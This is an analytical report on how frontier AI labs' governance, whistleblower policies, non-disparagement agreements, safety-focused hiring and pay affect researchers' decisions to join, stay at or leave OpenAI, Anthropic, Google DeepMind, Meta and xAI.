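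Employees also had reasons to distrust the board, which refused to give specific reasons for dismissing Altman. Helen Toner, another former director, testified that the decision had no single cause and rested on a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. A pattern is harder to explain to worried employees than a single scandal. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification. McCauley testified that the board, meanwhile, heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and calling the dismissal an "evil coup". Someone who had joined OpenAI because of the nonprofit could have signed the employees' letter in good conscience, believing that the directors were wrecking the organisation they were supposed to protect.

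Fear that the company would collapse seems the best-supported explanation for why employees signed. Sutskever gave this explanation under oath, the former employee gave it independently, and it accounts for people who signed without trusting Altman. But two accounts don't establish the motives of 700 others, and no one surveyed the signatories about their motives at the time.

Microsoft's offer made it unusually easy for OpenAI employees to threaten to leave, because they could expect to keep their colleagues, their chief executive and much of their work. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company made contingency plans to hire them. No nonprofit controlled Microsoft, so anyone who had joined OpenAI mainly for its nonprofit control should have found Microsoft a poor substitute. Yet nearly everyone threatened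 to go there. Many may have expected the board to give in, but the threat still suggests that nonprofit control was not what kept most people at OpenAI.

After Altman's return, candidates had good reason to doubt that the board could dismiss him again. OpenAI still grew quickly, so most recruits evidently didn't need a board that could overrule its chief executive. The people who did care may have reacted more slowly. Rosie Campbell, one of the twelve who later backed the brief, testified that OpenAI's mission had attracted her. She was concerned that the new directors had less safety experience than the old ones, but she stayed for another year. She left after OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team and she couldn't find another job there doing the work she wanted. Losing her team seems to have influenced that decision more than the change on the board did.

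### The trial of 2026

Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. An advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. The jurors didn't decide whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure, as Goldman explained in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

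The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI misled its recruits. Musk sued as a founder and donor, and even a win on the merits wouldn't have shown what recruiters told candidates or how many people believed them. An employee who feels misled about governance would have to show what the company promised her, which is difficult if the promise was made in a recruiting call. In November 2015, Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity, and he wanted researchers' employment contracts to refer to it. That might have avoided some of this uncertainty, because a candidate could give more weight to a clause in her own contract than to a general statement about the mission.

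### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has no controlling nonprofit. Like OpenAI's business, it is a public benefit corporation, a status that lets its directors delay a profitable model for safety but does little to make them do so. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* notes that no Delaware company of this kind has been held liable for failing to pursue its mission. Because both companies have this status, it also does little to help a candidate choose between them. OpenAI made much the same point in its response to the twelve former employees, some of whom had gone to Anthropic.

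Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can eventually choose most of the company's directors. Its trustees don't gain when the company's shares rise, so they may be more willing than investors to appoint directors who would accept a costly delay.

Employees could also matter in a dispute at Anthropic. OpenAI's staff defeated their board by threatening to leave. If thezvi is right, Anthropic's own rules let the founders overrule the Trust with staff support. A candidate judging how much protection the Trust offers would then need to consider her future colleagues. They may care more about safety than OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but they also own shares that could lose value if the Trust's directors slowed the company down.

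The former employees' brief offers indirect evidence about how candidates compare the two labs. If people did turn down Anthropic because of OpenAI's nonprofit, then Anthropic lost at least a few safety-minded candidates over governance. Other choices suggest that governance is rarely decisive. One of Anthropic's co-founders had joined OpenAI partly because it was a nonprofit, but left to start Anthropic, which wasn't one. While working for Anthropic, Jan Leike and Markov both argued that the nonprofit should keep control of OpenAI. They apparently thought OpenAI should honour its promise to the people it had recruited, but didn't insist on the same structure at their next employer.

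We can't tell from these cases how much the Trust itself matters to candidates. Someone who likes the Trust will probably also like Anthropic's safety research and the people who work there, and Karnofsky wouldn't pitch the company to a recruit on any single governance mechanism. Anthropic could ask candidates, before they accept or decline an offer, who can replace its chief executive. Those who don't know can't have weighed the details of the Trust, though some may still join because a friend who read them was reassured.

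## Whether whistleblower policies and freedom to speak matter to staff

A lab's whistleblower policy should explain whom employees can tell if they learn, for example, that their managers have misled a government about a model, and what might happen to them if they do. Few researchers join a lab expecting to report it to a regulator, but these policies could still affect where they work. Candidates might take them as evidence of how a lab treats dissent, and employees who can raise a concern safely might stay instead of resigning.

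### What a policy can promise

The Future of Life Institute scores whistleblower policies on 29 points, drawn partly from an international standard and EU law. To do well, a lab has to let staff report anonymously and let investigators reply without learning who made the report. It also needs an independent person to receive reports, a separate route for complaints about senior executives, deadlines for replying, and a list of the retaliation it forbids, such as demotion or harassment.

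OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff go to an outside authority, defined as regulators, law enforcement and legislators, without telling the company first. It doesn't mention independent evaluators such as METR, and it lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct. An employee worried about a model could therefore take her concern to California's attorney general without telling OpenAI first, but would presumably need permission to discuss confidential test results with METR. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI no points for protecting reports to specialist AI safety bodies, while Anthropic and Google got full marks.

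OpenAI also treats a worry about AI safety differently from an allegation of misconduct. Its compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision behind the concern and had enough information, which the company doesn't consider a formal investigation. The team can also pass the concern on to senior leaders or a board committee. An employee who thinks her managers made a reckless choice despite knowing all the facts may learn only that they had the authority to make it.

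### Which labs publish their policies

In the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 disclosures, OpenAI was the only frontier lab that had published a full whistleblower policy. Anthropic and xAI described theirs as private. Google DeepMind said its policy was public, but it meant Google's general code of conduct, and it also had several internal policies. Anthropic had so far only outlined its reporting channels, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

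Anthropic published a policy that December. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports AI company insiders, points out in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that it covers only breaches of Anthropic's safety plan. Other misconduct falls under policies that remain private. At first, reports went to co-founder Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concerned him. Anthropic has since added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something counts as a breach.

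The table compares the labs' positions in November 2025 and July 2026. The earlier scores, out of ten, come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

| Lab | Full policy public, November 2025 | Full policy public, July 2026 | Score, November 2025 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Only for breaches of its safety plan | 4.7 | 5.7 |
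| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | No | No | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Meta | No | No | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | No | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Google scores about as well as the labs that publish their policies because the institute also counted companies' survey answers. Meta's score more than doubled after it answered the survey. Candidates can't check these answers, and some may be too generous. OpenAI, for example, chose the answer that it broadly protects staff who go to regulators, journalists or civil society groups, but added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies.

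The institute also looked for evidence that the systems work, such as how many people use them and how many suffer retaliation, but no lab earned any points for this.

Few customers read whistleblower policies, which makes the policies a useful test of the Race to the Top, the idea that one AI company's safety practices can push its rivals to improve theirs. OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one in January 2026, less than four weeks after Anthropic published its own. The Information described this as OpenAI one-upping its rival and said it could pressure other companies.

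But there are other explanations. The nonprofit AIWI recalls in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that it had sent OpenAI a critique of the old policy, and that OpenAI said it was already working on a new one. California's whistleblower rules for AI companies had also just taken effect, and OpenAI's new policy refers to them. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a procedure for reporting any "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk, which is the wording of the California law. Neither Meta nor OpenAI mentioned losing recruits to a lab with a better policy. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still hadn't published full policies six months after OpenAI's revision, so competition for staff can't have put much pressure on them.

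### Vested shares and silence at OpenAI

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who left that April, refused to sign. According to AIWI, he risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI also cites a forum post claiming that more than 500 former employees were bound by such agreements for life.

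After the practice became public, OpenAI dropped the requirement and released former employees from their agreements unless the company had made the same promise in return. AIWI reports that in July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had broken federal whistleblower rules.

In June, current and former employees of AI companies, mostly from OpenAI, published the open letter Right to Warn. They argued that the companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, an appeal to labs to publish their policies, insiders wanted to be able to raise concerns anonymously with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. OpenAI published its first whistleblower policy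 that October. The current version still doesn't name an independent expert organisation that staff may approach.

The non-disparagement requirement can't have influenced many decisions to join OpenAI, since it was little known until people left. It also gave employees no reason to stay, because anyone who signed could leave with their shares. But it did limit how freely former employees could talk, which may have affected recruitment.

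Suppose a candidate calls five people who used to work at a lab. If former employees are free to speak, and each has a 40% chance of warning her about the lab's safety culture, she has a 92% chance of hearing at least one warning. If nine in ten former employees have signed an agreement not to criticize the lab and keep quiet even in private, her chance falls to 18%. She may then join a lab she would otherwise have avoided, without knowing the agreement exists.

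A lab that lets former employees speak can look worse than one that silences them, because more of their complaints become public. Candidates who compare labs by these complaints need to know what the former employees had to sign.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

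Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but gave no details. The three former employees each described what the company had told them:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which was examining the hack at the company's request. He said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
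- Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any, KJZZ reports.
- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her this access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it, but it hadn't finished doing so.

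In a joint letter, they said that board members and top executives had known about their contacts with outsiders, according to Engadget. They also denied leaking information to the press about how hard OpenAI's newest model was to monitor.

Both sides' accounts of Korbak and Balesni's dismissals could be partly true. OpenAI may have had a rule about what staff could tell METR, and the two researchers may have believed their jobs required them to say more. To judge this, outsiders would have to know what the researchers shared and who had approved it. thezvi writes that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the dismissals believed the researchers because of the company's history. He also acknowledges that a company with good reasons for a dismissal may be unable to publish them.

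Whoever is right, other employees can't easily tell what is allowed. The letter asked OpenAI to explain how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A research leader at OpenAI told staff the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. As thezvi points out, OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it. He thinks it can reassure people only by giving something up to show that arguing hard for safety doesn't damage their careers.

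No public evidence shows that the dismissals changed how many people apply to OpenAI, accept its offers or resign. The news reports appeared within days of the letter, too early to show such an effect. David Robinson resigned that month, but the reasons he gave concerned how OpenAI releases its systems.

If the dismissals frightened employees, they might first respond by saying less, which a count of departures would not show. Safety staff who work with outside evaluators have the most reason to worry. An engineer who speeds up training runs may never need to speak to METR and could easily think the dismissals don't affect them.

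### Whether candidates can use these policies

AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier labs and found that a large share didn't know about or understand their company's internal reporting system. In its anonymous survey, one person said they were poorly informed about the procedures and that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected that anyone who used the official channels would suffer "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically found out who had taken whistleblowing training.

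AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, and those who talk to a whistleblower organisation may be unusually suspicious of their employers. Still, if employees feel awkward asking about the policy, a candidate trying to impress a recruiter will probably find it even harder to ask. If the company publishes the policy, she can read it without revealing her interest.

A researcher choosing an employer still has to work out how much protection a company's whistleblower policy would give her. American companies can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason, and AIWI warns that an internal policy creates no enforceable rights unless the company explicitly grants them. Reporting internally can also be risky. AIWI says that three-quarters of successful whistleblowers in an SEC programme first raised their concerns inside their companies, but that people who reported internally account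 for 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented.

If three-quarters of all whistleblowers report internally first, these figures would mean that those who do are about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who go straight to the regulator. The real difference could be much smaller or larger, because successful whistleblowers aren't typical.

A candidate may learn more from a company's past behaviour than from its policy. Meta's policy scores fairly well, but the Future of Life Institute notes that Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about the company, faces a $50,000 penalty each time she breaches her non-disparagement agreement. A British AI engineer claims that Google unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his claim.

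AIWI has also designed a survey with Coventry University for employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft's AI division. It covers what concerns people might raise, what stops them, and how their company evaluates concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report, but there are no public results yet.

The survey may show how many people trust their company's reporting channels, but it is unlikely to show whether policies attract recruits. It is open only to people who already work at a lab, and AIWI doesn't intend to compare companies. Participants can also leave out their employer's name, which protects them but makes it harder to link trust to a particular policy.

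### Joining, staying and leaving

Whistleblower policies probably matter more to people who already work at a lab than to people deciding whether to join. Suppose a candidate sees a 5% chance that she will ever need to report something serious, retaliation would cost her $2 million, and a good policy would lower the chance of retaliation from 40% to 20%. Once she has found a serious problem, the policy is worth 20% of $2 million to her, or $400,000. When she is deciding whether to join, it is worth only 5% of that, or $20,000 over her whole time at the lab.

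A good whistleblower policy won't necessarily keep a researcher at the lab after she reports a problem. If her managers fix it, she has less reason to leave. If they thank her and do nothing, she may resign sooner than if she had never reported it, because she can no longer tell herself that they didn't know.

AIWI has published the stories of six named whistleblowers from AI and technology companies. All six tried internal channels first, and only one still works for the company concerned. This fits the idea that people leave when internal reporting fails, but AIWI chose these cases from public sources, which rarely cover people whose employers listened to them. Most of the six also worked outside the frontier labs.

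AIWI also found 16 cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which insiders went to journalists anonymously. Six concerned OpenAI and five concerned xAI. Anonymity can let people speak out and keep their jobs, so a lab may have many worried employees and few resignations. But speaking anonymously isn't always safe. In one of these cases, insiders disclosed that OpenAI's security team had used a special version of ChatGPT, with access to staff messages and email, to work out who had seen leaked information.

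AIWI argues that good reporting systems make employees more loyal, but its evidence comes from other industries. Retention rates at the labs are also weak evidence. OpenAI was the first to publish a whistleblowing policy and kept a smaller share of its recruits than Anthropic or DeepMind, but SignalFire's figures cover people hired well before OpenAI published. OpenAI also published after a scandal that could have driven people away. If labs tend to publish when staff are already angry, publication will coincide with high turnover even if the policy helps retain staff.

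Exit interviews could help show whether whistleblower policies matter to staff. A lab could ask everyone who leaves whether they had raised a safety concern and what happened next, then compare those who had with people who raised similar concerns and stayed. If the policies mainly affect whether people stay, those whose concerns were ignored should leave more often than those who got a proper answer. Employees would probably be more honest with an outside researcher than with the company's HR department.

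### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has the most specific rules. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), it covers any developer that has begun training a model with at least 10^26 computing operations, and sets stricter rules for those with large revenues. The Future of Life Institute writes in its summary that companies may not retaliate against covered employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Employees who use the required anonymous reporting channel must also get monthly updates.

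The act protects only some employees, whom AIWI describes as those responsible for addressing critical safety risks. AIWI praises OpenAI for apparently opening its reporting channel to everyone, but a capabilities engineer at a lab with a more restrictive policy might not be able to count on the act's protections. AIWI also notes that OpenAI's policy doesn't promise the monthly updates, although the company may provide them in practice.

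The US has no equivalent federal law for AI. A bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act was introduced in May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*, but it had not become law when AIWI reviewed OpenAI's policy in January 2026. Older laws protect some whistleblowers, but the Supreme Court has ruled that the anti-retaliation rules in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, don't cover people who report only inside their company. An employee who follows her lab's advice to raise concerns internally first could therefore have less protection than one who goes straight to the SEC.

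EU law protects more people, including former employees and job applicants. According to Longterm Wiki, its protection for people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act starts in August 2026. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for companies that develop advanced models include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (METR, 2026). The code gives publishing a whistleblower policy as an example of a healthy attitude to risk. But xAI still had no public policy in July, so a candidate can't assume that a signatory has published one.

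A whistleblower law that applies to every lab can shrink the advantage of a good policy without removing it. Suppose a candidate thinks the chance of retaliation is 40% at a lab with a bad reputation and 10% at one with a good reputation. If a new law halves both, the difference falls from 30 percentage points to 15. She would be safer at either lab, but would have less reason to choose the one with the better reputation.

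The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets, though Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53. If labs thought their own policies helped them attract staff, they would have a reason to resist such laws, but their stated concern about trade secrets is enough to explain the lobbying.

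Labs can still compete for staff by promising more than the law requires. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, point out that American whistleblower protections vary greatly in how well they work, so a clear written promise from an employer may be worth something. The main protection in SB 53 is for reports to the authorities, which don't include METR. A lab could state exactly which results its researchers may discuss with METR and promise not to punish them for doing so. The dismissals at OpenAI suggest that safety staff would value such a promise. A safety researcher choosing between two similar offers might well care about it, while most capabilities engineers would have little reason to.

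## How safety enters the hiring process

Some labs choose researchers partly by their attitude to safety. So if a lab's staff care about safety, its commitments may have attracted them, or its interviewers may have selected for that attitude.

### What labs ask of applicants

Anthropic's hiring page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, lists seven principles for staff, including "Ignite a race to the top on safety" and "Put the mission first". The company tells applicants for technical jobs that interviewers will ask what motivates them. It also offers to match shares that employees donate, up to a quarter of their grant, which mainly appeals to people who plan to give away a lot of money. An Anthropic advertisement for a recruiter includes showing candidates the company's "mission, culture, and values" among the duties.

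OpenAI's *Interview guide* lists "alignment with our mission and values" among the things the company cares about and recommends that candidates read its charter. OpenAI (2025) also advised applicants to prepare a thoughtful answer to why they want to work there. But OpenAI's mission is to build safe AGI that benefits everyone, and an applicant who mostly wants to build AGI can endorse that as sincerely as one who mostly wants it to be safe.

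Google DeepMind describes the danger more bluntly but asks less about applicants' beliefs. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026) advertises a team that aims to reduce "existential and catastrophic risk", but lists only skills and experience as qualifications. DeepMind may not need to ask about beliefs, since few people apply to such a team without caring about its subject. Where a lab advertises can also affect who applies. An older DeepMind notice for alignment jobs appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already worry about AI.

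Meta and xAI present safety mainly as technical work. In *Research Engineer, Preparedness* (2026), Meta wants people to build tests and write reports that it "can trust during high-stakes launches". xAI's advertisement for a safety job, *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), opens with space exploration and the company's plans for superintelligence. For an interpretability job, xAI listed a short call, two technical interviews, a discussion of a past project and a meeting with the team. None of these is a values interview, although the team could still assess a candidate's values at the meeting.

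### Anthropic's culture interview

Every Anthropic candidate has a culture interview. Mills reported in August 2026 that an interviewer had asked one applicant how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Others remembered a milder question about safety and revenue, perhaps because Anthropic suggests questions without fully scripting them. A user of Blind, an anonymous workplace site, wrote that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer" when they admitted they would be unhappy.

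Two former employees told Axios that the question about worthless shares is a recent addition to the interview, and posts on Blind suggest that interviewers were asking it in 2025. The interview itself is much older. In *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup's Culture in Hypergrowth* (2024), published by Bain Capital Ventures, Anthropic's president says the company has held one "since day one". The 80% retention rate that SignalFire published covers people who joined by early 2023, so the question probably did not affect it, but an earlier version of the interview may have.

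Amodei says the interview also helps candidates learn what Anthropic is like. The question about shares may lead candidates who find it absurd to withdraw and make those who like it keener to join, so the interview can attract people as well as select them. But a candidate can say she wouldn't mind losing her shares without giving anything up.

### How selection can look like attraction

Suppose two labs have identical safety plans, safety teams and pay. Each has 1,000 applicants good enough to hire, all of whom would accept an offer whatever the lab promised about safety. Of these, 300 care a lot about safety. Suppose also that they are harder to lure away with money, so at either lab 90% of them would stay for at least two years if hired, compared with 70% of the others.

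Lab B hires 100 people without asking about their values. About 30 of them care about safety, and 76 of the 100 are still there after two years. Lab A has 1,000 applicants, 300 of whom care about safety, and gives them all a culture interview. Of those who care, 270 (90%) pass, as do 210 (30%) of those who don't. Lab A then hires 100 of the people who passed. About 56 of them care about safety, and 81 of the 100 are still there after two years.

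Labs A and B have the same safety plan, and it changed nobody's decision about where to work, so the plan doesn't explain why A's employees worry more about AI and stay longer than B's.

The numbers are invented, but they show that even an imperfect screen can produce a noticeable gap in retention, in this case five points. SignalFire found a gap of two points between Anthropic and DeepMind and 13 between Anthropic and OpenAI. Selection could easily account for the two-point gap. It is less likely to explain all of the 13-point gap, particularly as OpenAI also looks for agreement with its mission.

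Candidates can learn what interviewers want to hear. Mills cites a Bloomberg report that some people pay thousands of dollars for coaching or for mock interviews with engineers from top AI companies. If practice raised the pass rate among lab A's indifferent applicants from 30% to 70%, only about 36 of its 100 recruits would care about safety, not many more than at B. Yet nearly all 100 would have told an interviewer that they cared, and they might tell a journalist the same.

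To distinguish attracting safety-minded researchers from selecting them, a lab could survey applicants confidentially before screening them and compare the results with a rival's. If, for example, 45% of lab A's applicants cared about safety and only 30% of lab B's did, something about lab A must have drawn them before any interviews. But that might be its reputation or existing staff rather than any particular safety commitment.

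Commitments could also affect how long researchers stay. In the example, people who care about safety stay longer at both labs because they are less tempted by money. If they instead stayed because their lab kept its promises, they would start leaving when it broke one, even though the promises hadn't influenced their decision to join.

### What safety staff earn

In December 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness and warned that it would be "a stressful job" (Fortune, 2025). The job advertisement, *Head of Preparedness*, listed a base salary of $555,000 plus shares. The new head would lead a small team and oversee tests for dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them. They would also make sure the results "directly inform launch decisions", but the advertisement didn't mention any power to stop a launch.

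The first quality OpenAI listed for the job was motivation to make frontier AI safe, but it evidently didn't expect motivation to be enough, and the salary it offered attracted a lot of attention. That salary was still much smaller than the packages Meta had offered leading researchers that summer. Dylan Scandinaro, who left Anthropic for the job, had presumably been well paid already.

Pay for less senior safety jobs varies widely. In January 2026, Anthropic was advertising a base salary of $315,000 to $340,000 for the role of *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. It wanted people who "care about the impacts of AI" and had some familiarity with safety research. By March, it was advertising the same role at $350,000 to $500,000. In August, Google DeepMind offered $174,000 to $253,000 for safety engineers in the United States. Meta offered about $154,000 to $217,000 for a *Research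 Engineer* on its AI trust team. These figures leave out shares, and the jobs may differ in seniority.

A comparison within one company avoids some of these problems. xAI's safety job paid between $180,000 and $440,000, while xAI offered up to $600,000 for work on post-training, the stage when a lab refines a model after its initial training. Safety staff may accept less because they value the work. But xAI may pay more for people who improve its models, or it may have wanted someone more senior for the post-training job.

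Anthropic's offers are even weaker evidence of how much pay individuals would give up, because candidates can't negotiate. Someone who would have joined for $300,000 and someone who would have refused anything below $349,000 could both accept the same $350,000 offer.

### Whom employers want

MATS, a programme that pairs trainee AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 about the people they needed. The interviewees reported a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. This left little time for training, so organisations wanted recruits who could already work independently. They trusted a recommendation from a respected colleague more than interviews or publications.

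Managers at frontier labs mostly chose existing engineers for jobs building safety measures into products. Outsiders had a better chance in safety research, where specific expertise or a strong commitment to the mission could help. Employers expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI took over more of it.

If a lab relies on recommendations from safety researchers, it will mostly hire people who have spent time among them, so it can build a team that cares about AI risk without asking candidates about their values. Because senior researchers are scarce, they have more power to compare labs' commitments and ask for changes, while a junior researcher may be glad to get any offer.

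These findings are impressions from a small number of interviews, and only some of the employers were labs. MATS also has an interest in the conclusion that training programmes are a valuable source of recruits.

### Training programmes as a route in

MATS says that about 80% of its alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security and that around 10% have helped found startups in the field. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay found a similar share working in safety among 647 alumni of nine programmes, including MATS. Most of those still in the field worked for nonprofits. Clay collected the profiles from LinkedIn and judged quickly, without a formal definition, who counted as working in safety, so this estimate is only a rough guide.

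Most of these graduates are probably choosing between a frontier lab and a nonprofit rather than between two labs. A lab's safety commitments might matter more to that choice than to one between Anthropic and OpenAI, because many of the graduates have doubts about working at any frontier lab.

Anthropic also runs its own programme, which pairs fellows with a company mentor for a four-month research project. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and Anthropic reports that over 35% of past fellows later joined it to work full-time on safety. The company doesn't say how many fellows received offers, so the share who accepted is unknown. Fellows also get to know their future colleagues before deciding, so they may join as much for the people as for any safety commitment.

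Critics worry that safety programmes end up supplying capabilities staff. Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647 alumni, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. In a 2024 survey, MATS found three alumni who said they worked on capabilities, two of them on pretraining at Anthropic. These numbers are small, but the Anthropic programme has since broadened. According to USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school that advertised it to students, the programme now has tracks in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine learning systems. Applicants still need an interest in the company's mission of reducing catastrophic risks, so the programme could bring people who care about safety into work that mainly makes models more capable.

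### What a candidate can check

In *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, 80,000 Hours advises candidates to judge a lab's intentions by its expensive actions, such as large investments and corporate deals, rather than by its statements. It also warns that most employees will honestly praise their company, but that labs select people who believe in their decisions. 80,000 Hours last revised this advice substantially in 2024, so its remarks on individual labs are dated.

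People who lose faith in a lab are more likely to leave it. Suppose 100 people join and half come to distrust its safety promises. If 30 of those 50 leave, along with 10 of the others, a third of the remaining staff distrust the promises, compared with three-quarters of those who left. A candidate would therefore underestimate distrust by speaking only to current staff and overestimate it by speaking only to former staff. She should talk to both, and check whether the former employees had to sign agreements that limit what they can say.

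Before signing, she can verify what is in writing:

- The contract and share agreement should show whether she would face a non-compete or a non-disparagement agreement, and what would happen to her shares if she left.
- Past versions of the safety plan show which promises the lab has weakened. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it blamed competition and a lack of regulation, according to Fortune (2026). A candidate could ask which of the remaining promises would survive if a rival pulled ahead.
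- The offer should name her team and describe her work. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging people who applied for jobs reducing catastrophic risks to try for other roles. A written description won't necessarily stop a lab from reassigning her later, but it makes a change easier to notice.

A candidate can ask her future manager how much computing power the team requested last quarter and how much it received, when it last delayed a launch, and who can overrule it. The manager may refuse to answer because the details are confidential. If he answers, someone who recently left the team may be able to say whether his account sounds right.

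A candidate can learn some things about a company only by working there, such as how her manager reacts when she objects to a launch that everyone else wants. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends keeping enough savings, and enough friends outside the company, to be able to quit. A fellowship would give her a few months to watch how colleagues disagree, though she might see little of how executives decide on a release.

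A candidate can ask these questions more easily once she has an offer, because the lab has already decided to hire her. Anthropic says it will give candidates time to finish interviewing elsewhere, so she may be able to ask two labs the same questions. If she turns one down because of its answers, she can tell the recruiter why, as Amodei's Race to the Top requires.
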